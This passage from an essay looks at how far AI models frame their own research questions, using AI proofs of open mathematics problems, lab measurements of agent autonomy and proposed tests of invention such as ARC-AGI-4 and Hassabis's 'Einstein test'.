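The models failed to solve more than nine in ten of the problems in the October evaluation, including P ≠ NP, the most famous question in computer science. Aaronson is sure that this was not for lack of trying. In thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says that the company also tried other major problems without success in the August evaluation. But failing to solve a problem that nobody else has solved tells us little about whether an ability is borrowed.

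One part of Roitblat's argument still holds, because people posed nearly all of these problems and did so in well-structured form. His further claim that this is the hard part is now difficult to defend. Khot's conjecture can be stated in one sentence, and if stating it had been most of the work, someone would have finished the rest long before 2026.

A model also has to frame problems of its own while working on a proof. OpenAI's model had to work out, without being told, that a new code would help and what properties the code needed, and then search for one. Simon's architect worked in the same way, by turning a large, vague task into a series of small, clear ones. A mathematical conjecture is much less vague than a family's wish for a house, though, because it is clear when the work is finished.

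### Where good questions come from

A second problem from quantum computing shows how much work can go into a well-structured question. In 1998 Lance Fortnow and John Rogers asked a broad question about whether quantum computers have a large advantage over ordinary ones when the data is random. People turned this into a precise problem over the next eleven years:

1. Another 1998 paper showed that if a quantum algorithm consults its data *T* times, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits of the data, of degree at most 2*T*.
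2. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis saw what would follow if every such polynomial that varies enough had one bit with a large influence on its value. An ordinary computer could look up that bit, then find the next influential one, and soon predict the quantum algorithm's answer for most data.
3. In 2009 they conjectured that such a bit always exists.

The third step no longer mentions quantum computers. Some of the people who later worked on it barely cared about quantum computers and just wanted to solve the polynomial problem. In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof obtained by running an internal Claude model in the startup's own research harness. Aaronson does not know how much the harness contributed. The model solved the problem, but people had realised that a question about physics and computing could be turned into one about polynomials.

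This is the kind of contribution Roitblat has in mind, but few researchers make it often. Moshkovitz spent about seventeen years on Khot's question, and graduate students built research programmes around Aaronson and Ambainis's. Everyone else who has worked on the Riemann hypothesis has worked on a problem that Riemann posed in 1859. Doctoral students commonly get their first question from a supervisor. If we required researchers to pose their own major problems before we called them intelligent, we would exclude many excellent mathematicians.

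Researchers do, however, make the important choice of which existing question to work on, and they can drop it when another looks more promising. One of OpenAI's August results proved that non-sofic groups exist, settling a central open question in group theory. thezvi reports that two models already available to the public, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, then proved the same thing in their ordinary chat interfaces. The models had the ability before anyone used it on that problem. He concludes that the barrier is often just asking the right question. Knowing that an answer was within reach may also have helped, since it would give people a reason to keep trying.

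Models are showing early signs of changing the question. In August Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude could not prove it but found a different result, which Anthropic calls an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Claude then offered to write up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Noticing that a failed attempt has produced something else of value is a normal part of research, and it requires some judgement about what is valuable. Still, Anthropic had chosen the area, and its mathematicians worked out how the result related to earlier work.

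The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on its October release say in a statement, which Aaronson reprints, that the future of mathematics cannot consist only of understanding what AI laboratories produce, and that mathematicians must be able to formulate their own questions. thezvi writes that nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures, though he expects that to take little more time.

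### How much of the work goes unaided

Mathematics is unusual because one proof can settle a question. Most research consists of many smaller tasks, and two AI laboratories have measured how many of those tasks their systems can do alone.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its code, but about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

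The two percentages are not comparable. OpenAI's agents either finish a task or fail, while a code change at Google that needed one sentence of guidance could fall in the same category as one that a person mostly rewrote. Both figures also concern tasks that people had already chosen, so an agent could complete all of them and still be unable to decide what to do next.

Both cases lack a human comparison. A new engineer also gets assignments from someone else, asks colleagues for advice and has to change code after a review. If a company counted every change that a second person had influenced, most of its junior staff and some of its senior staff would look very dependent. The difference is that people expect a new engineer to need less help each year. OpenAI's figure doubled in seven months, but much of that increase presumably came from new models rather than from agents that learned on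 the job.

The contrast with mathematics is still surprising, because a company whose model can prove the Unique Games Conjecture has agents that fail three times in four at some engineering tasks of a few hours. One likely reason is that a conjecture comes with everything needed to understand it, while an engineering task depends on unwritten information, such as why a colleague set up a system in a certain way. Simon listed this kind of information as missing from ill-structured problems. This evidence suggests that models now depend on people more for context than for insight.

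### Tests of invention

A test of invention would ask a system to come up with something its testers had not specified. ARC Prize plans to release such a test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. Its designers could have either a program or people mark the answers, and both options have drawbacks. A program can mark them only if somebody has already defined success, which makes the problem well structured in at least that respect. People may fail to recognise a good idea they did not expect, a risk Silver and Sutton raised about experts who judge a recipe by reading it.

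Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an "Einstein test". Developers would train a model only on text from before a certain date, such as 1911, and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

The result would depend heavily on what testers ask. If they tell the model that Newton's theory of gravity conflicts with special relativity and ask for a theory that resolves the conflict, they have framed the problem for it, as Khot did for everyone who worked on his conjecture. If they ask only what is wrong with the physics of 1911, the model has to find the problem too. Running the test with both prompts, and with several in between, would measure how much framing the model needs, which may be more informative than whether it passes.

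One famous discovery is also a poor sample. A model might miss general relativity but make a dozen lesser discoveries, or it might propose fifty theories of gravity, one of which happens to be right. Testers would do better to use hundreds of later discoveries from many fields and count wrong proposals as well as right ones. The model would have to be weaker than today's, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use. It could therefore fail because it had too little to learn from, rather than because models of this kind cannot invent.

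The mathematical results already pass one version of this test, in which the cutoff date is the present. The training text could not have contained the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, because the proof did not yet exist. Hassabis's version would add a subject without a proof checker, where a theory can be consistent and still be wrong about the world. Einstein's theory, for example, had to explain a small discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury, and during an eclipse in 1919 astronomers tested its prediction about the bending of starlight. A model restricted to old text could use the already published measurements of Mercury, but it could not request a new observation.
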